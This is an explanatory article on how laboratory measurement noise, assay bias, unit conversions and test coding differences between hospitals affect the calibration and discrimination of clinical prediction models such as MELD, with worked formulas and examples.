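# Robustness of Clinical Prediction Models to Measurement Noise, Unit Changes and Coding Changes Across Sites

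## What a clinical prediction model takes in and how its accuracy is judged

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer an event such as death within 90 days. Its inputs, called predictors, come from the medical record and include age, vital signs, laboratory results and diagnosis codes. Some models are regression equations short enough to work out by hand, while others are machine-learning systems with thousands of inputs. Doctors use the estimates to decide who needs surgery or closer monitoring, and transplant organisations use them to rank people waiting for an organ.

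Developers usually build a model from the records of a few sites (hospitals, laboratories or health systems), and other sites then apply it to their own patients. The same patient can have different inputs at a new site, because its laboratory may use another manufacturer's test or report results in another unit, and its staff may record the same diagnosis under another code. A model is robust to these differences if they barely change its estimates for the same patient in the same condition.

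### The MELD score

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) uses three blood measurements to rank candidates for a liver transplant. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears, and the INR is a standardised measure of how slowly blood clots. Doctors first used the score to predict death after a shunt procedure in the liver, and it entered transplant allocation in 2002, according to *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems*. The original formula, as de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, give it, is:

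MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and creatinine and bilirubin are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The rules set any value below 1 to 1 and any creatinine above 4.0 to 4.0.

For a patient with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, a bilirubin of 2.0 mg/dL and an INR of 1.5, creatinine contributes 9.57 × 0.405 = 3.88 points, bilirubin 3.78 × 0.693 = 2.62 and the INR 11.20 × 0.405 = 4.54. Adding the constant of 6.43 gives a total of 17.47 points. Because the formula uses logarithms, multiplying a lab value by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Doubling creatinine, for example, adds 6.6 points whether it rises from 1 to 2 mg/dL or from 2 to 4.

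De Ferrante and colleagues took weekly snapshots of the waiting list at Eurotransplant, which shares organs among a group of European countries. Of the patients in these snapshots with a score between 15 and 24, 9.5% died or left the list because they were too ill within 90 days. Another 18.7% received a transplant in that time, so the risk without a transplant was higher than 9.5%.

Newer versions have replaced this score in practice. MELD 3.0, which the United States adopted in 2023, adds albumin and sex, introduces interaction terms and lowers the creatinine cap to 3.0 mg/dL (OPTN, *Improving Liver Allocation*). Eurotransplant has used its own refitted score, which includes sodium, since 25 March 2025, and its *reMELD-Na calculator* warns that most online MELD-Na calculators do not apply to that score. The original is the running example here because it has only three inputs and no interactions,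 so anyone can trace the effect of a changed input by hand.

### From analyser to model

The creatinine of 1.5 passes through several systems before it reaches a formula, and its value, unit or label can change along the way.

A laboratory result depends on the analyser that produces it. Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, followed nine tests for a simulated patient at hospitals in Nebraska and Texas. For each hospital, they used the average result that laboratories with the same instrument had obtained on portions of one reference specimen. Troponin I, a marker of heart damage, was 14 pg/mL for the Nebraska hospital and 44.1 pg/mL for the Texas hospital. Each result was within its hospital's reference range, but a doctor who judged 44.1 by the Nebraska limit of 21 would suspect a heart attack. Results for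 the metabolic panel, which includes creatinine and bilirubin, were comparable because the manufacturers had calibrated their instruments to a common material.

The analyser sends its number to the laboratory information system, the laboratory's database, which attaches a unit, a reference range and a test code. For D-dimer, a clotting marker, one hospital reported 278.721 ng/mL and the other 0.368 mcg/mL. In a common unit, the second result is about a third higher than the first, but a program that ignored the units would treat it as far lower. Pooled databases contain many such problems. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) reports that only 73.1% of 6.34 billion laboratory records from cancer patients had the correct unit before corrections.

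LOINC is the international code system for laboratory tests, with more than 104,000 codes. Laboratories have their own names for tests, and someone has to match each name to a LOINC code, which *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* describes as historically difficult. The two hospitals that Luu and colleagues studied used different codes for three of the six tests the team compared in detail. German university hospitals had the same problem with creatinine, for which several codes can be suitable depending on unit, specimen and method. When a hospital's code was missing from the researchers' list, the patient appeared to have no creatinine result, according to *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*. Even results with the same code may not be comparable, as was the case for the two D-dimer results.

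An interface then sends the result to the electronic health record in a standard message format, HL7 Version 2. Many of its fields are optional, so a valid message can omit information. Neither hospital's record displayed the instrument or method. When one hospital sent its results to the other, the receiving hospital's laboratory tab also lacked the specimen source. A model developer working from the health record therefore often cannot tell why two sites' values disagree.

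The feature pipeline is the software that extracts records and turns them into model inputs. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes two pipelines for one infection model at the University of Michigan. Developers trained the model on data from a research warehouse, which received records between a day and a week after staff entered them. The live version used feeds with a delay of under eight hours. Both pipelines sorted each numerical result into one of five bins and gave the model a yes-or-no input for each bin, so a small shift in a laboratory value has no effect if the value stays in its bin, but switches one input off and another on if it crosses into the next.

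The model's own rules are applied last, and they can hide differences between patients. MELD's lower limit, for example, makes a creatinine of 0.7 count as 1.0. The limit can also hide errors. De Ferrante and colleagues excluded 107 patients with impossible values, such as zero for all three tests. The formula would raise each zero to 1 and return 6.43 points, the score of a patient with healthy results. Missing updates had a similar effect at Eurotransplant, where a candidate whose score expired dropped to the minimum of 6.

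### Measures of accuracy

The linear predictor of a regression model is the weighted sum of its inputs. MELD points are a linear predictor on their own scale. A logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, converts its linear predictor *L* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*)). A linear predictor of 0 gives a 50% risk, and a linear predictor of −2.2 gives a 10% risk.

A decision threshold is the value at or above which the model's users act. *Liver transplantation in Acute-on-Chronic liver failure* reports that US guidelines from 2013 recommended placing patients with a MELD score of 15 or more on the waiting list. The example patient is 2.5 points above that threshold. For models that produce probabilities, the threshold reflects a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*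 (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat correctly. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable range for that threshold at 5% to 40%.

The same team tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and the results illustrate most of the standard measures.

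Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The c-statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the share of pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without that the model ranks correctly. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91, so the woman with cancer had the higher estimate in 91% of pairs. The AUROC depends only on rank, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

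Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies, and two numbers summarise it. The calibration intercept measures whether estimated risks are right on average. Analysts calculate it by fitting a logistic model to the new patients, with the weight of the original linear predictor fixed at 1, and estimating the constant. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which would raise an estimated risk of 10% to about 20%.

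The calibration slope shows whether the estimates are too spread out. Analysts fit the same kind of model but leave the weight of the linear predictor free, and the fitted weight is the slope. A slope below 1 means that high estimates are too high and low ones too low. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, 75% of patients with an estimated risk of 90% would have the event, as would 25% of those with an estimated risk of 10%. The slope for ADNEX was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1.

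The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For an estimate of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. The score also depends on how common the event is. Where half of all patients have the event, a model that gives everyone a 50% risk scores 0.25.

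### Three changes between sites

When a model does worse at a new hospital, three different things may have changed.

The patients may differ, which epidemiologists call a change in case mix. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of ovarian cancer models across 17 centres, where 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. Discrimination also drops when patients are more alike, because their risks are closer together. In a test of 104 cardiovascular models, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data, and greater similarity among patients explained about a third of the fall. According to *A causal viewpoint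 on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), a pure change in case mix should affect a prognostic model's discrimination but not its calibration, and a diagnostic model's calibration but not its discrimination.

The link between inputs and outcome may differ, so that patients with identical true values have different risks. This happened over time with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Survival improved, perhaps because of better anaesthesia and surgery, even though patients' risk profiles worsened. The c-statistic did not steadily decline.

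In other cases, only the recording of the inputs differs, while the patients and their risks stay the same. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, use the term measurement heterogeneity for cases where two sites measure the same input differently. One of their examples is a hospital replacing its blood glucose monitor with another manufacturer's, which is calibrated differently. Unit changes and coding changes also alter the record but not the patient. The Michigan pipelines are an unusually clean example because Ötles and colleagues ran the same year's 26,864 hospital stays through both. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the pipelines on at least one patient-day, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The AUROC was 0.783 with warehouse data and 0.767 with live data, a difference small enough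 to be due to chance.

Outcome data alone often cannot distinguish changes in how inputs are recorded, such as noise, units and codes, from changes in the link between inputs and outcome. Suppose a second hospital's creatinine results run 20% high. Each patient whose creatinine lies between the limits gains 9.57 × ln(1.2) = 1.7 MELD points, and the example patient moves from 17.5 to 19.2. Patients at that hospital would then die less often than their scores imply, as they would if its care were better. Only a comparison of the two assays on the same specimens would reveal the cause. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* lists different equipment and assays among the reasons an input's apparent effect varies between sites.

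In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) describe a mismatch in definitions as "different variables with the same name". They suspect that real differences in disease and clinical practice cause many of the failures to transport between sites, but knew of no experiment measuring how much each cause contributes.

All three changes can also happen at one hospital over time. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for this reason, no model is ever permanently validated. A test at one hospital reflects its particular patients, instruments and habits at the time. They cite a COVID-19 mortality model that other researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled c-statistic was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths could fall anywhere from 0.23 to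 1.89, so the same model might overestimate deaths fourfold in one place and underestimate them by almost half in another. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want more validation, including a local study before a hospital adopts a model. They add that even good results from dozens of sites would not guarantee good performance at the next.

### Accuracy over a population and for one patient

Every measure above averages over many patients, so a model can keep its average accuracy while its estimate for a particular person changes a lot. To measure how much, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. The models came from 594 combinations of modelling method, definition of the inputs, treatment of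 missing data and source hospital, each repeated on 100 random training samples.

With 10,000 patients in each training sample, the average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93. But the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average and 0.99 in the worst case, compared with an average of 0.04 when only the random sample varied. At a treatment threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to treat a given patient, compared with 1% when only the sample varied.

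Measurement accounts for an unknown part of that spread. The team varied 33 choices about the modelling method, six about the definition of inputs and the handling of missing values, and three about the hospital, and the reported figure combines them all. The large training samples were also synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients. MELD provides a small example of the effect of refitting alone. ReMELD, a version with the same three inputs and new weights for Eurotransplant, gives the example patient 18.2 points instead of 17.5, although the c-statistics of the two formulas differ by less than 0.003 in de Ferrante and colleagues' comparison.

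Barreñada and colleagues argue that hospitals can justify using such a model if decisions based on it improve outcomes on average, provided that doctors treat the individual estimate as uncertain. The argument is sound for variation between equally good models, but recording faults are different because someone can find and fix them. In the Michigan comparison, the two pipelines' risk scores had a correlation of 0.9, yet 46 hospital stays had scores more than 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. For 41 of those stays, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days.

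Transplant candidates from many hospitals share one list, so their order depends on whether laboratories measure creatinine consistently. If one laboratory's creatinine results ran 20% high, its patients would move ahead of equally sick patients from everywhere else, whereas if every laboratory's results ran 20% high, most candidates would gain the same 1.7 points and their order would barely change.

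## How far laboratory results for the same patient differ

Creatinine results typically differ by a few percent between methods, less than the 20% in the earlier hypothetical example, while troponin results from two hospitals can differ threefold. Results for the same patient differ because of sample handling, random scatter in the assay, systematic bias between methods and devices, and fluctuation within the patient.

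### Sample handling

Some of the difference arises before the blood reaches an analyser. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, give the example of aspartate aminotransferase (AST), an enzyme doctors use as a marker of liver damage. Red blood cells also contain AST, so the result rises if these cells burst during collection or transport. The interpretation of the result can also depend on when the blood was collected and whether the patient had fasted.

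Laboratories have no general figure for the uncertainty from steps before and after the analysis. Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues (2017) argue in *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty* that nobody can quantify it, so their recommendations to Croatian laboratories cover only the analysis itself. The percentages that laboratories publish therefore understate the total uncertainty.

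Errors that look like handling problems can also come from the device. Luu, in *Laboratory Data as a Potential Source of Bias in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, describes two studies of HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous one to three months. In the first, three home tests that analyse fingertip blood all missed the accuracy goal of having at least 90% of results within 5% of a reference result for blood from a vein. In the second, central laboratories analysed fingertip blood from home collection kits and got results comparable to those for blood from a vein. Luu concludes that the home devices caused the error, which is plausible but rests on comparing two separate studies.

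### Random scatter of the assay

An analyser that measures the same specimen twice will give two slightly different results. Laboratories track this variation by measuring a control material of stable concentration, usually every working day. They express the variation as the analytical coefficient of variation (CVA), which is the standard deviation of these measurements divided by their mean.

*Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 months of these measurements from 32 analysers of one model in 29 Malaysian primary care laboratories. The median CVA was 1.7% to 1.9% for glucose, total cholesterol and triglycerides. For creatinine it was 2.7% with the more concentrated control and 3.5% with the less concentrated one, probably because background noise is a larger share of a weaker signal. A tenth of the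 analysers had a CVA above 6.1% for the less concentrated creatinine control.

Tests over shorter periods give lower figures. In *The EuBIVAS Project*, a European study of biological variation, the CVA for creatinine was 1.1% with an enzymatic method, because the team measured each person's samples in a single run on one machine. Long-term figures are more relevant to a prediction model, whose inputs accumulate over months or years, because they also include variation from recalibrations, new reagents and changes of staff.

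### Bias between methods and devices

Repeating a measurement reduces random scatter but leaves bias unchanged. Even identical analysers in one laboratory can disagree. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports control results for four machines at a university hospital in Ankara, all calibrated just before the study. The machines' average creatinine results for one control ranged from 210 to 216 µmol/L, a difference of about 3%.

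Calibration is meant to keep such differences small. Metrological traceability means that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects a patient's result to a reference. The chain starts with a reference material whose concentration specialists have determined very accurately. Manufacturers use it to assign values to a series of calibrators, and laboratories use the last of these, the working calibrator, to calibrate their analysers. Each step adds uncertainty. Ćelap and colleagues warn that different lots of the same calibrator can differ significantly, and that the EU rules then in force did not oblige manufacturers to state the uncertainty of each lot. A hospital's results can therefore shift when its laboratory opens a new lot.

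A test is standardised if a reference measurement procedure and reference materials exist and manufacturers have linked their assays to them. Where these are missing or incomplete, laboratories can only harmonise the test, which means bringing different methods into agreement by consensus or statistical adjustment. Harmonised results may agree with one another but still differ from the true concentration. According to Luu, an international consortium on harmonisation rates 70 of the 143 tests on its list as adequately harmonised.

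Standardising an assay can itself make new results inconsistent with older ones. Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes* that a worldwide recalibration of creatinine assays in 2009 generally lowered results. The weights of the original MELD formula were set before this recalibration.

Two results with the same test name and unit can mean different things because assays detect a substance indirectly. The Jaffé method measures creatinine through its colour reaction with picrate, but other substances in the blood can produce the same colour. Enzymatic methods are more specific to creatinine. Both methods give results in mg/dL or µmol/L. The LOINC code does not identify the instrument, so it cannot fully distinguish such results.

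For most patients the two creatinine methods agree well. *Impact of creatinine measurement methods on eGFR and GFR category assignment* reports a mean difference of 1.7% over the whole range and 1.2% for results below 1.5 mg/dL. Patients with liver disease may be an exception, because bilirubin interferes with the measurement. *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation* tested both methods on 396 combinations of creatinine and bilirubin prepared by weight. The methods needed different corrections to recover the true creatinine, and the size of the correction depended on both concentrations. The mixtures contained no serum, so the experiment isolates the interference but does not measure its size in patients' blood. The results still suggest that the 1.7% average is a poor estimate of the difference for people on a liver transplant list.

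External quality assessment, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, also shows a difference between enzymatic and Jaffé methods. However, processed control material may not behave like a patient's serum, a problem called lack of commutability. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* therefore compared processed material with untreated human serum. Each enzymatic procedure had much the same bias with both, except for three processed batches that probably contained an additive that interfered with the measurement. The bias of Jaffé procedures varied widely even with untreated serum, so the variation probably came from the method itself. A hospital could plausibly correct a steady enzymatic bias with a fixed factor, but no single factor would correct a bias that varies from sample to sample. Jaffé methods remain common, and were the most frequently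 reported type in the Brazilian programme that *Assessing laboratory performance for markers of kidney injury/function* analysed.

HbA1c assays are now well standardised because manufacturers calibrate them to one international reference system. A European trial with 2,166 laboratories and 24 manufacturers found low bias overall, although results still varied between laboratories (*Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*). *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* reports a bias between laboratories of −3% to +2.5% for HbA1c and −6% to +7% for plasma glucose. A true HbA1c of 6.5%, the usual threshold for diabetes, could therefore be measured as 6.3% to 6.7%, and a true glucose of 100 mg/dL as 94 to 107 mg/dL.

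Results also differ between bedside devices and the laboratory. In 63 patients at a South African diabetes clinic, the median HbA1c was 8.2% in the laboratory, 8.1% on a bedside device with fingertip blood and 7.8% on the same device with whole blood, according to *Evaluation of a point-of-care testing platform against a laboratory HbA1c measurement method*.

Results differ more for albumin, which MELD 3.0 uses. Many laboratories measure it with a dye, bromocresol green, while others use antibodies. Luu cites comparisons in which the dye method read 1.5% to 13.9% higher on average, with the largest excess in patients with low albumin. In individual patients the two methods differed by 0.2 to 11 g/L, so no general formula can convert one result into the other. Guidelines recommend blood thinners for patients with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder, once albumin falls below 25 g/L. Researchers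 calculated that using the dye method could leave 21% to 59% of patients with one form of the disorder without the appropriate treatment.

Troponin has the least comparable results of these tests. Laboratories measure either troponin I or troponin T, two different heart muscle proteins. More than a third of the cancer patients in *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin T and I Discordance* had raised troponin T but normal troponin I, a pattern consistent with chronic sources outside the heart. Different troponin I assays also disagree. *Performance Evaluation of the New High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I Immunoassay* compared the Abbott and Mindray assays and found a fitted line with a slope close to 1 (1.048) but an intercept of 21.4 ng/L. The samples ranged up to very high concentrations, so the line gives little information about agreement near the decision limit, where an offset of 21 ng/L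 would matter most.

The limit above which a troponin result counts as abnormal is usually the 99th percentile of healthy people, and it differs by device. *Cardiac troponin at the point of care* lists limits of 20.5, 23, 27.9 and 31.7 ng/L for four high-sensitivity bedside assays. A result of 25 ng/L would be abnormal on the first two and normal on the other two.

### Fluctuation within one person

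A patient's true concentration also changes from day to day, even in good health. The within-person biological variation (CVI) is the size of this fluctuation around the person's set point, and the between-person variation (CVG) is the spread of set points between people. *Meta Analysis for Creatinine*, in the Biological Variation Database of the European federation for laboratory medicine (EFLM), gives a CVI of 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 4.9%) and a CVG of 15.6% (12.1% to 17.5%).

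Older work used a within-person biological variation (CVI) of about 6% for creatinine. The estimate has since fallen, mainly because reviewers began to weight studies by quality, and the carefully controlled EuBIVAS study of 91 people has the most weight in the new average. The choice of assay hardly affects the estimate, as EuBIVAS found a CVI of 4.4% with an enzymatic method and 4.7% with a picrate method.

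Random analytical scatter and biological fluctuation are independent, so their variances add:

CV(total) = √(CVA² + CVI²)

With the Malaysian median CVA of 2.7% and a CVI of 4.4%, the total variation for creatinine is √(7.3 + 19.4) = 5.2%. For a patient whose creatinine averages 1.5 mg/dL, 95% of single results would fall between about 1.35 and 1.65 even if kidney function did not change. A perfect assay would reduce the total only to 4.4%. HbA1c varies much less within a person, so a better assay reduces its total more. With the CVA of 3.5% and CVI of 1.8% in *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes*, the total is 3.9%, and an assay with a CVA of 2% would cut it to 2.7%.

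Percentages like these also depend on the unit. Laboratories report HbA1c either as a percentage or in mmol/mol, and *Within-subject variation of HbA1c* notes that variation within a person appears lower on the percentage scale. This is because the two scales have different zero points. A scatter of 3% at 48 mmol/mol is 1.44 mmol/mol. That corresponds to 0.13 percentage points, which is 2% of the equivalent result of 6.5%.

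Doctors often need to know whether a change between two results is real. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest percentage difference that scatter and normal fluctuation are unlikely to explain:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVA² + CVI²)

The factor √2 accounts for variation in both results. *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For creatinine, the RCV is 1.414 × 1.96 × 5.2% = 14%, so a rise from 1.5 to 1.7 mg/dL is within normal variation, but a rise to 1.8 is not. The RCV is 16% at low concentrations, where the CVA is higher. For triglycerides, which have a CVI of 19.8%, Ridzuan and colleagues calculated an RCV of 55%.

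The formula has no term for bias, because bias cancels out if the same laboratory measures both samples with the same method, but this no longer holds when a patient moves to another hospital. If the second laboratory's results are 4% higher, a true rise of 10% appears as a rise of 14%, which is enough to reach the limit.

The RCV also poorly describes how much sick people's results change. For creatinine, Yilmaz and colleagues used a 99% confidence level, a CVA of 2.5% and a CVI of 4.7%, which gives an RCV of 19%. Scatter and normal fluctuation alone should make about 1% of repeat results differ by more than that. In a week of routine results, 17% of 5,484 creatinine measurements differed from the patient's previous result by more than the RCV, as did 21% of those from inpatients. Illness and treatment probably account for most of the excess. The CVI in the European database comes from healthy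 adults, so a simulation that uses it will show how much inputs vary when a patient's health is unchanged, which is less than they vary in a hospital's records.

### How much error laboratories accept

An analytical performance specification is the largest bias or imprecision that a laboratory accepts for a test. Ideally, studies of patient outcomes would set the limit, but few such studies exist, so laboratories mostly derive it from biological variation. Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data*, explain the usual formulas. Desirable imprecision is at most half the within-person variation:

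CVA ≤ 0.5 × CVI

At that limit, analytical scatter increases the total variation by 12%, because √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12. Desirable bias is at most a quarter of the combined biological variation:

Bias ≤ 0.25 × √(CVI² + CVG²)

Stricter ("optimal") and looser ("minimum") tiers use half and one and a half times these limits. For creatinine, with a CVI of 4.4% and a CVG of 15.6%, they are:

| Tier | Largest CVA | Largest bias |
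|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.25 × CVI = 1.1% | 0.125 × √(CVI² + CVG²) = 2.0% |
| Desirable | 0.5 × CVI = 2.2% | 0.25 × √(CVI² + CVG²) = 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.75 × CVI = 3.3% | 0.375 × √(CVI² + CVG²) = 6.1% |

The median Malaysian analyser meets the minimum standard for creatinine precision with the more concentrated control but not with the weaker one. Whether an analyser passes depends heavily on the estimate of within-subject biological variation (CVI). *Routine serum creatinine measurements*, a 2015 assessment of 26 analysers, used a CVI of 6.0%, which set the limit at 4.5%. Even for the sample pool with the worst results, 21 of the analysers met that limit. Some of those 21 might fail today's limit of 3.3%.

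Sandberg and colleagues criticize several of these rules. The factor of 0.5 is arbitrary, perhaps chosen because it is a convenient number. The bias formula dates from 1988 and was designed for the narrower purpose of setting how much bias laboratories can tolerate if they want to share one reference range. It allows up to 4.6% of healthy people to fall outside each end of the range, instead of the usual 2.5%, and assumes almost no random scatter, so the limit is too generous for a real assay. Because CVG depends on the population, the same assay could pass in one country and fail in another. Callum Fraser, who helped to develop the formulas, told the team that bias should be eliminated rather than tolerated.

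Many laboratories combine both limits into a total allowable error, calculated as 1.65 × the imprecision limit plus the bias limit. For creatinine that is 1.65 × 2.2% + 4.1% = 7.7%. According to Sandberg and colleagues, this sum has no mathematical basis and overestimates the acceptable error. Official limits can be even looser, such as the US federal limit for creatinine, which was 15% at the time of the Ankara study.

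These specifications are meant for doctors who compare a result with a reference range or an earlier result, and their formulas don't include a prediction model's weights or decision threshold. Two laboratories that both meet the desirable limit for creatinine bias can still differ by 8% if one's results run high and the other's run low. Whether this difference matters for a risk estimate depends on the model.

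### Rounding and "less than" results

Laboratories also lose information when they round results. If a laboratory reports creatinine to one decimal place in mg/dL, a result of 1.5 stands for anything from 1.45 to 1.55. If the true values are spread evenly over that range, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1/√12 = 0.029 mg/dL. That is 1.9% of a result of 1.5 but 4.1% of a result of 0.7, and the latter is more than the typical scatter of the assay. A laboratory that reports whole numbers in µmol/L loses almost nothing, because 1 µmol/L is only about 0.01 mg/dL.

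The limit of detection is the lowest concentration that an analyser can reliably distinguish from a blank sample. Laboratories often report anything lower as "less than" some value. Statisticians call such a result censored, since only an upper bound is known. Assays also have an upper limit, and laboratories may report results above it only as "greater than" some value.

Two hospitals with identical assays can send a model different inputs for identical blood samples if they process text results such as "less than 5" differently. If a pipeline discards the result because it is not numeric, the patient appears to have had no test. Removing the words turns the result into 5, while another common convention replaces it with half the limit, 2.5. In a model that uses natural logarithms, the choice between 5 and 2.5 changes the input by 0.69, and a replacement value of 0 has no logarithm.

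The share of patients whose troponin is too low to measure depends on the assay. Of the four high-sensitivity bedside devices in *Cardiac troponin at the point of care*, the most sensitive measured troponin in 84% of healthy people, while the manufacturer of another states only that at least half have a measurable level. An older bedside assay, Abbott's i-STAT, has a lower limit of 0.02 µg/L (20 ng/L), so it misses most of the normal range that the newer devices can measure. Censoring can also affect men and women unequally. On the PATHFAST device, 79% of healthy men but 53% of healthy women had a measurable level, so a value substituted for unmeasurable results would appear more than twice as often in women's records.

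## How measurement differences between sites change calibration and discrimination

A constant measurement bias makes a model's estimates too high or too low on average, while extra random scatter makes them too extreme and worsens the ranking of patients. Calibration depends on how measurements differ between the site where developers built the model and the site that uses it. A model built on noisy data stays well calibrated wherever the data are equally noisy, but it can become badly calibrated at a hospital with better instruments.

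### The error model

Luijken and colleagues relate two measurements of the same input with one equation:

W = ψ + θX + ε

X is the more precise measurement, such as a patient's weight on a clinic scale, and W is the less precise one, such as the weight the patient reports. X may still contain some error. The constant ψ (psi) shifts every result by the same amount, the factor θ (theta) stretches or shrinks the differences between patients, and ε (epsilon) is random noise with an average of zero. In the comparison of the Abbott and Mindray troponin assays, θ is the slope of the fitted line and ψ is its intercept.

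Error is random if ψ is 0 and θ is 1, leaving only noise, as when one scale gives slightly different readings each time. It is systematic if ψ or θ has some other value that is the same for patients with and without the outcome. For example, changing the glucose monitor may shift all results, and heavier people may understate their weight by more than lighter people do, making θ less than 1. Error is differential if ψ, θ or the amount of noise differs between patients with and without the outcome. This can happen once doctors start using a model, because they may weigh the patients they worry about and accept a reported weight from the rest.

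Whether a bias is a shift or a stretch depends on how the model uses the input. If creatinine results run 20% high, the bias is a stretch (θ = 1.2) in a model that uses creatinine untransformed, but a pure shift in MELD, which uses the logarithm of creatinine.

### Reliability and the calibration slope

Fitting a model estimates how an input's recorded value, including its error, relates to the outcome. Noise weakens that relation, so a noisy input gets a smaller weight. That weight is still right at another site if the input is equally noisy there.

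The size of the effect is easy to derive for a single input that has a normal distribution with the same variance, σ², among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, give the input's weight in a logistic model under this assumption:

β = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the input's averages in patients with and without the outcome. Random noise leaves both averages unchanged but adds its own variance to σ². The weight therefore shrinks to β multiplied by the input's reliability, which is the share of the variance in recorded values that reflects real differences between patients:

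reliability = var(X) / (var(X) + var(noise))

Strictly, var(X) is the variance within each outcome group. At a new site, the right weight is β times the reliability there, but the model still uses β times the reliability at development. The calibration slope is the right weight divided by the weight in use, and β cancels out:

calibration slope ≈ reliability at use / reliability at development

Suppose that X has a standard deviation of 1 within each outcome group and that patients with the outcome average 1.2 higher than the others. Without noise, the weight would be 1.2. If the noise at development has a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the weight is 0.96. If the noise at the new site has a standard deviation of 1.0, the reliability there is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the right weight is 0.6. The calibration slope at the new site is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

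If half of all patients have the outcome, the model estimates a risk of 87% for a patient whose recorded value is 2 above the midpoint between the two groups. At the new site, only 77% of such patients have the outcome. For a value 2 below the midpoint, the model estimates 13%, but the true share is 23%.

The ratio is exact when the input is normally distributed with equal variance in both outcome groups, and an approximation for logistic models in general. If the input is instead normally distributed across all patients, noise flattens the risk curve a little more. In this example, the slope would be about 0.58 instead of 0.63 if the odds of the outcome quadruple with each standard deviation increase in the input.

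Systematic error has simpler effects than noise. In the example, a shift of 0.25 in the new site's results adds 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 to every patient's linear predictor, so the calibration intercept is −0.24 and a patient with an estimated risk of 50% has a true risk of 44%. If the results are stretched by a factor θ without noise, the calibration slope becomes 1/θ. For example, if results run 20% high and the model uses them without a logarithm, the slope is 1/1.2 = 0.83.

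A model fitted to precise measurements can lose calibration when it is applied to noisy ones. In a simulation of a million patients, Luijken and colleagues fitted a model to precise measurements and then refitted it to noisy measurements of the same patients, and the calibration slope was 1 each time. When they applied the original model to the noisy measurements without refitting it, the slope fell below 1. Researchers had long assumed that measurement error did not threaten a prediction model's validity, because a model can predict well even if its weights are biased estimates of the true relations. An earlier mathematical analysis by Khudyakov and colleagues supported that assumption by showing that error leaves calibration intact, but Luijken and colleagues explain that this result holds only for a model refitted to the noisy data.

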